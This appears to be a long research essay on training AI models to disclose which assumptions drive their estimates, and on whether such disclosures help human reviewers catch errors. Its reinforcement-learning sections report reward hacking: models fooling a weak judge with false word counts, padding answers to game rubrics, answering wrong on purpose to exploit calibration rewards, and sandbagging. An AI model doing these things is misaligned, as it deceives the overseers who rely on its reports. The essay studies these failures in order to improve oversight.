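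Even a clear advantage has several possible explanations, one of which is similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that no model resembles a given model more than itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another result from Song and colleagues, in which models were no better at predicting their own temperature setting, which controls how random their wording is, than other models' settings. However, the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations held even when the other explanations came from stronger models. It also held for Gemma models that don't reason before answering, so it did not come only from models seeing their own reasoning.

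Another explanation is that Qwen predicts the effect of removing a hint by answering the question without the hint and reporting the result. Llama can do the same, but its answer will often differ from Qwen's. On this explanation, Qwen would have privileged access, but it would not be observing its own reasons.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that for a model to count as introspecting, it must have privileged access to its internal states, and its report must come from a part of the computation that represents its own processing. Accuracy alone can't establish the second condition. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models learned to predict labels derived from their internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input predicted the labels just as well, so the task had not required privileged access.

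Singh and colleagues describe the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result, but it is open to another reading. When the models learned Macbeth's choices, they may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". A model could then retrieve that fact without examining how it makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Singh and colleagues add that the weights on each feature are hidden only from someone who sees a single conversation. Anyone who can collect enough choices can estimate them, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

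### Does the overseer need it?

For most purposes, an overseer only needs the disclosure to be right. If GPT-4o's report of its preferences comes from a stored fact, the report is just as useful as long as the fact is accurate and up to date. If a second model trained on the same reruns is equally accurate, the overseer can use that one instead. The overseer could then choose a model from another developer and would not have to rely on the analyst model to describe itself honestly.

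Privileged access adds almost nothing to a disclosure about an explicit analysis, but it would be more valuable when there is little outside evidence. An overseer may receive a single forecast from a model they cannot question again, or the forecast may depend on an assumption that isn't in the prompt. Even when reruns are possible, asking the model takes fewer queries. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 choices to estimate each agent's weights, but only ten questions to get the model's averaged report. However, a wrong report is also hardest to detect when outside evidence is lacking. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes uses, people must always validate such reports with more rigorous methods.

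Tools that read a model's internal activity are not yet a good substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three such tools, and none improved its predictions of what an edit would do. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

### A proposed training recipe

These methods could be combined to train a model to disclose the assumptions that most affect its estimates. The procedure below is a proposal, as no published study appears to have trained a model on assumptions ranked by computed sensitivity. The closest study is probably *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes finding the word that most influenced each of a model's classifications and training the model to give explanations built around that word.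 The proposal would replace the word with an assumption and the classification with an estimate.

1. Generate several thousand explicit analyses across different fields, each with a decision that depends on the result. Delete an important factor from some of them and leave the others complete.
2. Compute the sensitivities and switching values of each analysis by rerunning it, with ranges that the model being trained did not set.
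3. Train the model on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether halving the treatment effect would reverse the recommendation.
4. Then train it on short disclosures that a program has written from the computed results.
5. Throughout, penalise drift in the model's ordinary answers.
6. Test it on types of analysis that were absent from training, and on unwritten estimates.

The health agency's estimate could supply two of these training examples, one from before a good prevalence survey and one from after. The correct disclosure would list prevalence first before the survey and the treatment effect first after it, so a model that had learned always to list prevalence first would get the second example wrong.

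If the factor deleted from the agency's formula is treatment by patients' own doctors, the target disclosure should include that omission and the point at which such treatment would reverse the recommendation. But if every training example had a missing factor, the model would learn to report one whether or not it existed, so the training set also includes complete analyses to teach the model when there is nothing to report.

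When a model doesn't write out how it reached an estimate, the training labels have to come from its behaviour. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a suitable method. The researchers ran a model ten times on a prompt, then ten more times with each segment of the prompt removed, and measured how much less often it gave its original answer. They kept only prompts on which that answer appeared in at least 70% of the original runs, so that chance variation would not be mistaken for sensitivity to a segment. For a numerical forecast, the label could be the average change in the number when a segment is removed. This would not cover assumptions that the model supplied itself, because they are not in the prompt and so can't be removed from it.

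Steps 3 and 4 are in this order because, in the CHIVE results, yes-or-no training generalised well and explanation training did not. The disclosures for explicit analyses could leave blanks for a program to fill in, so that the model doesn't learn to invent figures. For unwritten estimates, the model could give the probability that a change would reverse its recommendation, which an evaluator can score. It could leave out exact switching values until tests show that it gets them right.

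A fair test would check whether the trained model beats its untrained version, a strong outside reader like Opus, and a fixed list of the assumptions that usually matter in each field. If it just matches the list, it has learned only what disclosures look like. The test should also include a second model trained on the same examples, to show whether any advantage depends on the model describing itself.

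Training will probably produce large gains on analyses that resemble the training examples, given how much models improved on planted hints and random preferences. It is much less certain that these gains would transfer to estimates with no written calculation behind them. Plunkett and colleagues found that training on known preferences improved reports of native ones, but the question had exactly the same form both times. Hase and Potts changed the form of the question and saw no transfer. Going from a spreadsheet to a forecast with no calculation behind it would be at least as large a change, so it makes sense to test that transfer first, on a small scale, before anyone pays for thousands of analyses.

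## What happens to honest disclosure when models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can make disclosure more accurate, discourage it or leave it to chance, depending on what the grader rewards. OpenAI has trained a model to admit its shortcuts by rewarding the admission separately from the answer, but this works best for faults the model can recognise, and it can't recognise many hidden assumptions. When disclosure isn't rewarded, small models from almost identical training runs can differ enormously in how often they admit failure. None of these experiments rewarded a model for ranking the assumptions behind a number, so they apply only by analogy to disclosing which assumptions affect the number most.

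### Graders that prefer confidence

Suppose a model drafts several reports for the health agency. Some simply recommend funding the screening programme, while others recommend funding it unless prevalence is below 2%. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to the same request, and training favours those with a positive advantage:

advantage = response's reward − average reward of the group

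If the grader consistently gives 0.82 to the plain reports and 0.80 to those with the condition, training pushes the model towards leaving the condition out.

Graders tend to mark down uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models, which developers train to imitate human preferences, were 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. People have a milder form of this bias. In the human ratings that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Both results concern general hedging, such as "I'm not entirely sure", which gives the reader nothing to check. Graders may penalize a specific condition less, such as the one about prevalence.

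### Gaming a reward for disclosure

A developer could reward disclosure directly, but then the model may learn to list everything. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with another model grading its responses against a list of criteria. About 90% of the weight in these lists rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After the model was trained on the medical questions with a strong grader, judges using the criteria preferred its responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, the same judges preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. Completeness had improved by about one point on a seven-point scale, but conciseness had fallen by almost three and factual correctness by 0.85. The length limit used in scoring disclosures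 would remove much of the incentive to list everything.

The model may also name assumptions that hardly affect the decision. A sentence about the town's population is true and easy to quantify, but the population barely matters to the choice. Graders often miss this difference. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the grader had awarded 36% of the credits that reference judges unanimously rejected to answers that met only part of a criterion, and 21% to answers on roughly the right topic. The model can also simply claim to have done the work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed to satisfy the criteria when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still score it highly.

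A subtler trick is to choose an analysis that is easy to describe accurately. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied a similar problem in question answering. Their models gave an answer and a confidence c, and one family of rewards combined correctness with a Brier penalty of weight k:

reward = 1 − k(1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −kc² if it is wrong

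A model that has probability p of being right, and honestly reports p as its confidence, expects a reward of p − kp(1 − p). It can instead get about zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero. When k is 2, the expected reward for honesty is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 1/2. When k is 1, it is p², so an honest attempt is the better choice whenever the model has any chance of being right.

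The experiments largely matched the theory. On hard questions about texts with some passages removed, a small model got 21% right when trained only for correctness, 20% when trained with k at 1, and 10% when trained with k at 2. On one set of mathematics problems, the model trained with k at 2 gave almost no correct answers.

A model scored on how well it predicts its own analysis could similarly type "1,000 cases" into the spreadsheet instead of calculating the figure. The disclosure "no input would change this result" would then get a perfect score. Setting k to 1 would not necessarily prevent this, because Tan and colleagues' guarantee applies to answers that are simply right or wrong. It is safer to score disclosures on analyses that someone else wrote, or to keep the reward for disclosure from influencing how the model writes the analysis.

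### Rewarding an assumption that a rerun can confirm

A program can check a model's claim that a particular change would reverse the recommendation by making the change and rerunning the analysis. But no number of reruns can confirm that every defensible change would leave the recommendation intact. If training rewards the claim "this recommendation is robust" whenever the reward's own tests find no problem, it will sometimes reward a model for making that claim without good grounds.

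Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the same imbalance in computer programs. Their models could call a program correct, which always earned a reward b, or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed, which earned r if the input worked. If a model's attempts to expose a buggy program succeed with probability p, honesty should survive when

p × r / b > 1

One model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning. If answering "correct" earns a reward of 1, a working counterexample therefore has to earn more than about 1.36 for attempting one to have the higher expected reward.

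In tests on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. In runs just below it, honesty sometimes recovered, because the check rewarded the model for finding better evidence. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, the model stayed honest or became honest again in five of the runs with the check, while honesty collapsed in all nine runs with the lottery.

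However, a larger reward for honesty can make models worse at recognising correct work. When p × r / b was 3, the two models trained on programs recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74% before training. Training for sensitivity disclosure could likewise produce a model that calls every recommendation fragile. These were small models on narrow tasks, and the right reward for disclosures would have to be found by experiment.

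### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty without making it compete with the other goals of an answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession, which is a separate report on that answer.
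3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and adds any uncertainties or judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. The score affects only the confession and never the reward for the answer.

According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers used confession training 25% of the time, on different examples from the ordinary training. If the agency's model had taken its prevalence figure from an outdated survey, it could say so in a confession without lowering the reward for its answer. But if developers used confessions to penalise the answers, the model would have a reason to hide its faults.

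In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model followed instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke them. The share would be one in ten if the model broke instructions in 44% of cases, and half if it broke them in 8.8%.

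The most encouraging result comes from an experiment with a weak judge. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with the required word counts, whatever their actual length. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to confess in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the rewards. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession is usually easy to accept, because the model can point to the sentence with the wrong number of words.

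This reasoning applies well to disclosures about an explicit analysis, because rerunning the analysis can confirm them. It applies less well to a forecast made without a calculation, because the model may have no evidence to point to and the judge may find a false explanation as convincing as a true one.

Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. That is reassuring about deliberate deception, but failing to notice is the main difficulty with hidden assumptions. A model that never considered that patients might get treatment from their own doctors could write an honest confession that doesn't mention it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and still not reveal problems they didn't know to ask about.

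Better checking can help with some of these errors. In an informal, small-scale replication, Abhishu found that making models count every word removed most of their wrong confessions. A model could similarly run a sensitivity analysis before writing its disclosure.

It is also unclear how much confession training improves honesty rather than thoroughness. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, it was generally more likely after training to say outright that it had failed an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure. Confessions appeared to get worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), where the model admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't explain why.

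Barak and colleagues also tested whether confessions help a monitor detect the influence of a hint or a bias, which is closer to sensitivity disclosure. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. This is not very surprising, because a model can be influenced by a hint without breaking any instruction. It can also rely on a weak prevalence figure without breaking one, so a developer would have to make naming load-bearing assumptions one of the objectives.

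*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the report further from the main answer. Its honest persona uses an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the persona cannot change that answer. Confession training, by contrast, updates the same weights that the model uses for everything else. However, an adapter does not make the model aware of assumptions it has overlooked.

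### Disclosure that nobody rewards

Many developers will train models only for correct results and hope that existing habits of disclosure survive. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to combine four numbers to reach a target, such as making 29 from 2, 3, 4 and 5. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 135 of which admitted failure. They then ran reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions.

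After reinforcement learning, the models' solve rates ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, and the share of failures they admitted ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. That share averaged 0.628, compared with 0.677 before training, and ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. Training therefore did not consistently suppress admissions, but a developer who looked at only one run could have seen a large drop or a large rise. The test problems were ones the starting model had failed and admitted failing, but a broader set gave the same overall result.

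Very small numerical differences changed the outcome. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such configurations, admission rates ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while solve rates stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. When they repeated a run with the same configuration, the result was identical in all five attempts.

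The runs could also diverge late in training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later responses. The final admission rates ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, but the median standard deviation was 0.10.

The instability also affects phrases unrelated to admitting failure. When the examples included "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 0.90. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after training. This suggests that developers should specify when a disclosure is required instead of relying on examples that happen to contain one.

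Feng and colleagues' remedy was to penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers:

objective = task reward − 0.04 × drift on failed, correctly formatted answers

The penalty reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089. Part of the reduction came from slower learning, since the unpenalised models had a standard deviation of 0.139 at the same average solve rate. The penalty also made the models somewhat less accurate. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, it lowered the solve rate by about eight percentage points.

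The results for larger models are less clear. At 7 billion parameters, admissions still varied widely, but so did solve rates. The penalty reduced the standard deviation of admissions from 0.28 to 0.09 across 19 pairs of runs, and this time the solve rate rose by about seven points. At 32 billion parameters, the researchers asked for admissions in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model to make them. Across eight runs, admission rates ranged from 0.056 to 0.628 by a conservative automatic count, and solve rates ranged from 0.302 to 0.619. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show as large a spread, so the problem isn't universal, and the study doesn't establish how common it is in deployed systems.

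The penalty preserves whatever the model already does, including bad disclosure. Rewarding admissions directly can increase them, but Feng and colleagues found that this cannot bring back a behaviour that no longer appears in the model's samples. A developer could therefore teach disclosure through supervised training on measured causes, then reward it from the start of reinforcement learning. It would still be worth repeating the whole process several times before trusting the result.

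### When a judge has to supply the reward

Some disclosures cannot be checked by computing a sensitivity. If a forecast depends on a governing coalition holding together, a judge has to decide whether that assumption matters and whether doubts about it are reasonable. Judging philosophical arguments is similar, since they have no answer key, but people can still assess whether a criticism challenges something the argument depends on.

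*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains expert ratings of 951 criticisms of arguments. One of the arguments is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the premise about what Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". The experts rated this criticism close to zero, because a report of someone's moral belief is still a factual claim. They gave nearly full marks to a criticism of the premise that all her beliefs are true, which implies that her moral views are true. Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken criticism fully correct and its strength at 0.9, in effect accepting the wrong load-bearing assumption.

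*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a blog post from August 2026, describes an attempt to train a better judge on these ratings. Before training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 29% of the worthless model-written criticisms in one test set at 0.9 or more, along with 10% of the worthless human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. Across five ways of dividing the data, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8.

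The bias towards model-written text is a serious problem for a reward, because a model writes all the text in reinforcement learning. If nearly a third of worthless disclosures can earn top marks, training will reinforce whatever those disclosures have in common. The 29% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the dataset's creators used other judges to select some of the model-written criticisms, including some those judges had wrongly rated highly.

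The trained judge might also have learned only to recognise style. Cooper and colleagues warn that their own long criticisms are almost always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak. The judge kept its advantage when researchers reworded the criticisms, which is evidence that it had not simply memorised the wording, but superficial cues can survive rewording.

The judge made no errors on the 58 worthless model-written criticisms in the test set, but with so small a sample, its true error rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, the judge would have about a one-in-three chance of wrongly accepting at least one response in a group of eight worthless ones, and GRPO would reinforce it. Training would also change the responses over time, possibly towards ones that the judge wrongly accepts more often. Nobody had yet used this judge as a reward when the post appeared, and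 its creators expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

### Choosing a remedy for each failure

| Failure | Separate reward for disclosure | Executed check | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a weakness costs reward | Removes the cost if the answer's grader never sees the disclosure | Helps if it pays more than the weakness costs | Helps if the judge does not penalise uncertainty |
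| Listing everything | No help alone | Works with a length limit | Unreliable, as judges may reward length |
| Naming harmless assumptions | No help alone | Works when the analysis can be rerun | Partial help |
| Choosing a stable-looking analysis | Removes the incentive if the reward cannot affect the analysis | Needs an independent analysis for comparison | May notice that something is missing |
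| Varying between training runs | Probably helps by making disclosure an explicit goal | Probably helps for the same reason | Probably helps, if its scores are consistent |
| Overlooking an assumption | No help alone | Works only if someone has put the factor on the list | May help if the judge thinks of it |

For an explicit analysis, a separate reward for disclosure works well with a check run as code. The separate reward lets the model be honest without losing reward for its answer, and the check determines whether the disclosure is right. The judge can then concentrate on omitted factors, and a program can test any the judge finds by adding them to the formula.

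When a model gives an estimate without writing out its working, counterfactual tests can still check its claims about facts in the prompt. Only a judge can assess its other claims, and that part of the reward should probably carry less weight until a judge has stayed accurate while a model was trained against it. A separate disclosure also has to reach the overseer. If a product shows the answer and the disclosure together, and developers later train on users' ratings of the whole page, naming a weakness could again lower the model's reward.

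## Do disclosed assumptions help people catch errors?

Disclosed assumptions probably help when they point to a specific problem that the reader can recognise, but the evidence is limited. No published experiment appears to have given reviewers a ranked list of load-bearing assumptions and counted how many planted errors they caught. In the closest studies, many people skipped the explanations, and people who studied an AI's analysis often missed serious flaws in it. In one series of experiments, people who could see the formula behind a bad prediction corrected it less than people who couldn't.

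### The steps between an error and its correction

A disclosure leads to a correction only if five things happen:

1. The error lies in an assumption, and not in something else such as a slip in the code.
2. The disclosure names that assumption.
3. The reader pays attention to it.
4. The reader knows, or can find out, that it is wrong.
5. The reader acts, by correcting the analysis or declining to rely on it.

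If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the chance of a correction is their product:

P(corrected) = P(in an assumption) × P(named) × P(read) × P(recognised) × P(acted on)

Suppose an analysis has 20 assumptions, one of which is wrong, and the overseer has time to check three. Suppose also that checking an assumption always reveals whether it is wrong. An overseer who picks three at random finds the error 3/20 = 15% of the time. If a disclosure puts the wrong assumption in its top three 60% of the time, an overseer who follows it finds the error at most 60% of the time.

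Real overseers will do worse. Suppose the disclosure names the faulty assumption 60% of the time, and overseers read it 80% of the time, recognise the error half the time and act on it 90% of the time. They then correct 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 22% of errors. A perfect ranking would raise this to 36%. With the original ranking, readers who recognise the error 80% of the time would raise it to 35%, so in this example better-informed readers help about as much as a perfect ranking. Disclosing assumptions doesn't help with coding slips, which aren't on the list. If coding slips make up a quarter of all errors, the share corrected falls from 22% to 16%.

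The 60% also needs some justification, because a sensitivity disclosure ranks assumptions by how much the result depends on them, not by how likely they are to be wrong. If all 20 assumptions are equally likely to be wrong, the top three contain the error only 15% of the time, the same as three picked at random. The ranking helps when you count only the errors that would reverse the recommendation. Suppose errors in five of the 20 assumptions would do that. A correct ranking would put three of those five at the top, so an overseer who checked the top three would find 60% of these errors.

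Random checking is a weak baseline, though. An epidemiologist reviewing the health agency's estimate would probably check the prevalence figure first even without a disclosure. The benefit of a disclosure depends on how well its readers would have chosen what to check without it, and only an experiment can measure that.

### Do people read the disclosure?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare forms of explanation but found that many participants hardly looked at them. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. Across the study, participants spent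 less than five seconds on the stage with the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the answer the AI then suggested and so had little reason to read further. In general, participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. The quick choices weren't careless either. Those made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the hard cases.

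It is reasonable for overseers to save their attention for disagreements, but they may then be least likely to read a disclosure when the analysis confirms what they already believed. An agency that already wanted to fund the screening programme could easily skip a paragraph about prevalence. A developer might reduce this problem by putting the condition in the recommendation, as in "fund this unless you think prevalence is below 2%", so that anyone who reads the recommendation also reads the condition.

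### Do they recognise the error?

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to review eight AI-written analyses of a TV company's sales. The participants read the methods and results in plain English, without the code. The study strongly encouraged them to find mistakes. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

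The group still didn't consistently detect any of the flaws, and all ten people missed some that could have led to a poor decision. Many of these flaws took no technical knowledge to spot. For example, most participants didn't notice that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although marketers know that holidays affect sales. Knowing this wasn't enough, because they also had to think of applying it to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. Participants were better at spotting faulty logic than things the AI had left out.

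Virk and Liu then tested two changes with 18 new participants. They divided every explanation into clearly separated steps, and for half of each participant's tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. This is fairly close to a disclosure of analytic choices, except that nothing indicated which choices mattered most. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. These were the numbers of people who noticed:

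| Format of the explanation | Noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

A clear layout may help people see a simple flaw, and a list of technical alternatives may distract them from it. But the groups were small enough that the differences could be chance, and on four of the other tasks, the participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the listed alternatives, so the lists may have worked just by making people think harder. If so, ranking the alternatives correctly might add less than hoped.

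Readers might find it easier to judge alternatives if they could see what conclusion each one leads to. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows this for open-ended questions, borrowing the idea of multiverse analysis from statistics. A user who asks whether we should fear death might first have to choose between seeing death as annihilation and seeing it as a transition to something else. The interface then shows the answers that follow from each choice, and the user can go back and choose differently.

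Fifteen students tried the new interface, five each on philosophy, poetry and rules for how an AI assistant should answer contested requests. The philosophy students wrote a short essay after up to 20 minutes with ChatGPT, then revised it after up to 20 minutes with the new interface. One reversed their answer, three made smaller changes to the argument or conclusion, and one only added open questions. One of the five worried about "losing the original question" among so many choices, but thought the interface had helped overall.

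Everyone used the new interface second, so some of the revisions may have come from the extra time. Ye and colleagues also didn't measure error detection, which would have been hard because the questions had no agreed answer. But their study suggests that people will reconsider a structural assumption when an interface presents it as a choice. A similar interface for the health agency could let users choose whether to count patients whose own doctors would have treated them anyway, and show 1,000 cases averted if those patients are counted and 300 if they aren't.

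In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated analyses, most of which contained errors. The analysts usually began by working out what the AI had done, and often turned to the data once something looked wrong. In one task, the AI had to compare hotels' current rankings with those from 2021. It stated its assumption that a column labelled "2021" contained each hotel's rank that year. This was wrong, and at least two analysts noticed the problem from the AI's explanation.

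Gu and colleagues observed that participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had clearly stated its assumptions. This is encouraging because the participants were professional data analysts and the mistakes were real. But the researchers used the AI's original responses and didn't control which ones included assumptions, so the errors may just have been more obvious in the tasks where the AI stated its assumptions.

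### Do they act on it?

Overseers can act on assumptions more easily if they can edit them. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two interfaces that allow this. One listed all the assumptions together, and the other presented them step by step with the code. Eighteen people used both interfaces and an ordinary chat interface to complete six tasks. On each task, the AI would make two mistakes unless the user intervened. For example, when asked to list the top-rated Nivea products, it overlooked the company's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings.

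Participants felt more in control with editable assumptions and found the AI's work easier to verify. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical." But in 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when at least one mistake remained:

| Interface | Attempts declared finished too early |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 13 |
| Assumptions listed together | 10 |
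| Assumptions step by step | 8 |

With 36 attempts per interface, the rates were 36%, 28% and 22%, and the differences were not statistically significant. An improvement from 36% to 22% would be valuable, but confirming it would take roughly 170 independent attempts per interface, so this study can't establish whether editable assumptions help people catch errors. Researchers should measure detection directly, because participants felt much more in control whether or not they caught more mistakes.

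Participants found it easier to get problems fixed than to notice them. When a participant stopped too early, the researcher pointed out the remaining problem, and only seven of the 108 attempts ultimately failed. The participants could mostly read the code, so once they knew what was wrong, they could usually get it fixed.

Beginners may find that step harder. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 60 sessions in which 20 people with no training in data visualisation asked ChatGPT to chart data about films or cars. ChatGPT sometimes made important choices without disclosing them, and across sessions it alternated between totals, averages and medians. That choice could easily be load-bearing for someone deciding which film genre to invest in, because a genre with many films can have a large total profit but a poor average. Participants checked little, and when they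 tried to get problems fixed, they sometimes failed repeatedly. A disclosure for readers like these would have to name the assumption and include a way to correct it.

### General warnings and marked errors

Specific help seems to work better than general warnings. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to plausible but false AI output. In one, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, much as the step model does, and note that most studies measure only reliance. When a warning doesn't change reliance, such a study can't show whether people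 ignored it or took it seriously but failed to find the error.

A recent experiment with planted errors produced a very large effect, but it marked the errors for the reader. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, showed 90 people ten statements about visitors to an online shop. Four of the statements were wrong. One exaggerated a ratio of 1,844 to "over 2,000", and another gave a figure for visitors aged 45 to 70 that actually covered all ages, because the analysis had left out the age filter. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the code, and a third saw a panel with the analytic steps and results behind each claim. They rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate):

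| What participants saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statements and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statements and analytic steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Participants who saw only the statements had nothing to check them against, and they rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. The panel highlighted each planted error in red and was always right, so its very strong result mostly shows that people believe a checker. The code group is a better guide to unaided checking because nothing was highlighted. They rated the wrong statements well below the correct ones, even though more than half the group had little or no coding experience. Their average rating for a wrong statement was still about neutral, so many of them were not confident that it was wrong.

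A sensitivity disclosure would probably have a smaller effect than the red highlighting, which identified the error for the reader. A reader told that the recommendation reverses if prevalence is below 2% still has to judge whether 5% is right. Law and colleagues also measured only how accurate the statements seemed to participants, and they acknowledge that participants might not have made better decisions.

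### When a disclosure makes things worse

The best evidence that extra information can backfire comes from four experiments involving 3,800 people in total. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. The formula added this amount regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was much too high.

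Participants who could see the formula, including its large figure for bathrooms, stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got the same result when they scaled the prices down to typical US levels. They suspected that the detail had overwhelmed the people who saw the formula, so in the last experiment they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments. Among those participants, the gap essentially disappeared.

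The formula listed all the parameter assumptions, but the error was structural. A disclosure that ranked the population, prevalence and treatment effect might likewise distract reviewers from the missing term for treatment by patients' own doctors. The comparison has limits, because a full formula is not a short ranked list and the participants were members of the public. Still, it is another reason to reserve a place in every disclosure for something the estimate leaves out.

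Another possible safeguard is to ask reviewers for their own judgement first. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who could see the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw it in the earlier experiments. An agency could ask reviewers to write down which assumptions they would check before it shows them the disclosure. But this may make reviewers less willing to change their minds. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed.

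A clear explanation can also raise trust without improving judgement. When the AI contradicted their first choice, Spillner's participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations made participants with no experience of AI much more willing to switch, but they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). These are exploratory results from small subgroups, so the exact figures may not replicate. Blanchard and colleagues similarly report that explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

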